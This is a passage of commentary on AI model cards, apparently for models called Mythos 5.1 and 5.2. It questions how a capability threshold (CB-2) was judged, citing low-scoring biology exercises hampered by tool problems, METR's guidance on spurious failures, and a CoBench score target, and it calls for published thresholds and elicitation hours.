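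Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the next card, for Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model didn't reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. In that card's biology exercise, no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The teams also had serious trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic said wasn't necessarily the model's fault. Under METR's guidelines, problems like these would be spurious failures to fix before anyone relied on the score.

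Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85% on CoBench, a test of diagnosing engineering problems that its staff had already solved. Readers who think 85% is too high can dispute it before the next model's score comes out. The next CB-2 decision would be much easier to check if Anthropic also published a similar figure for the biology exercises and the number of hours spent on elicitation.
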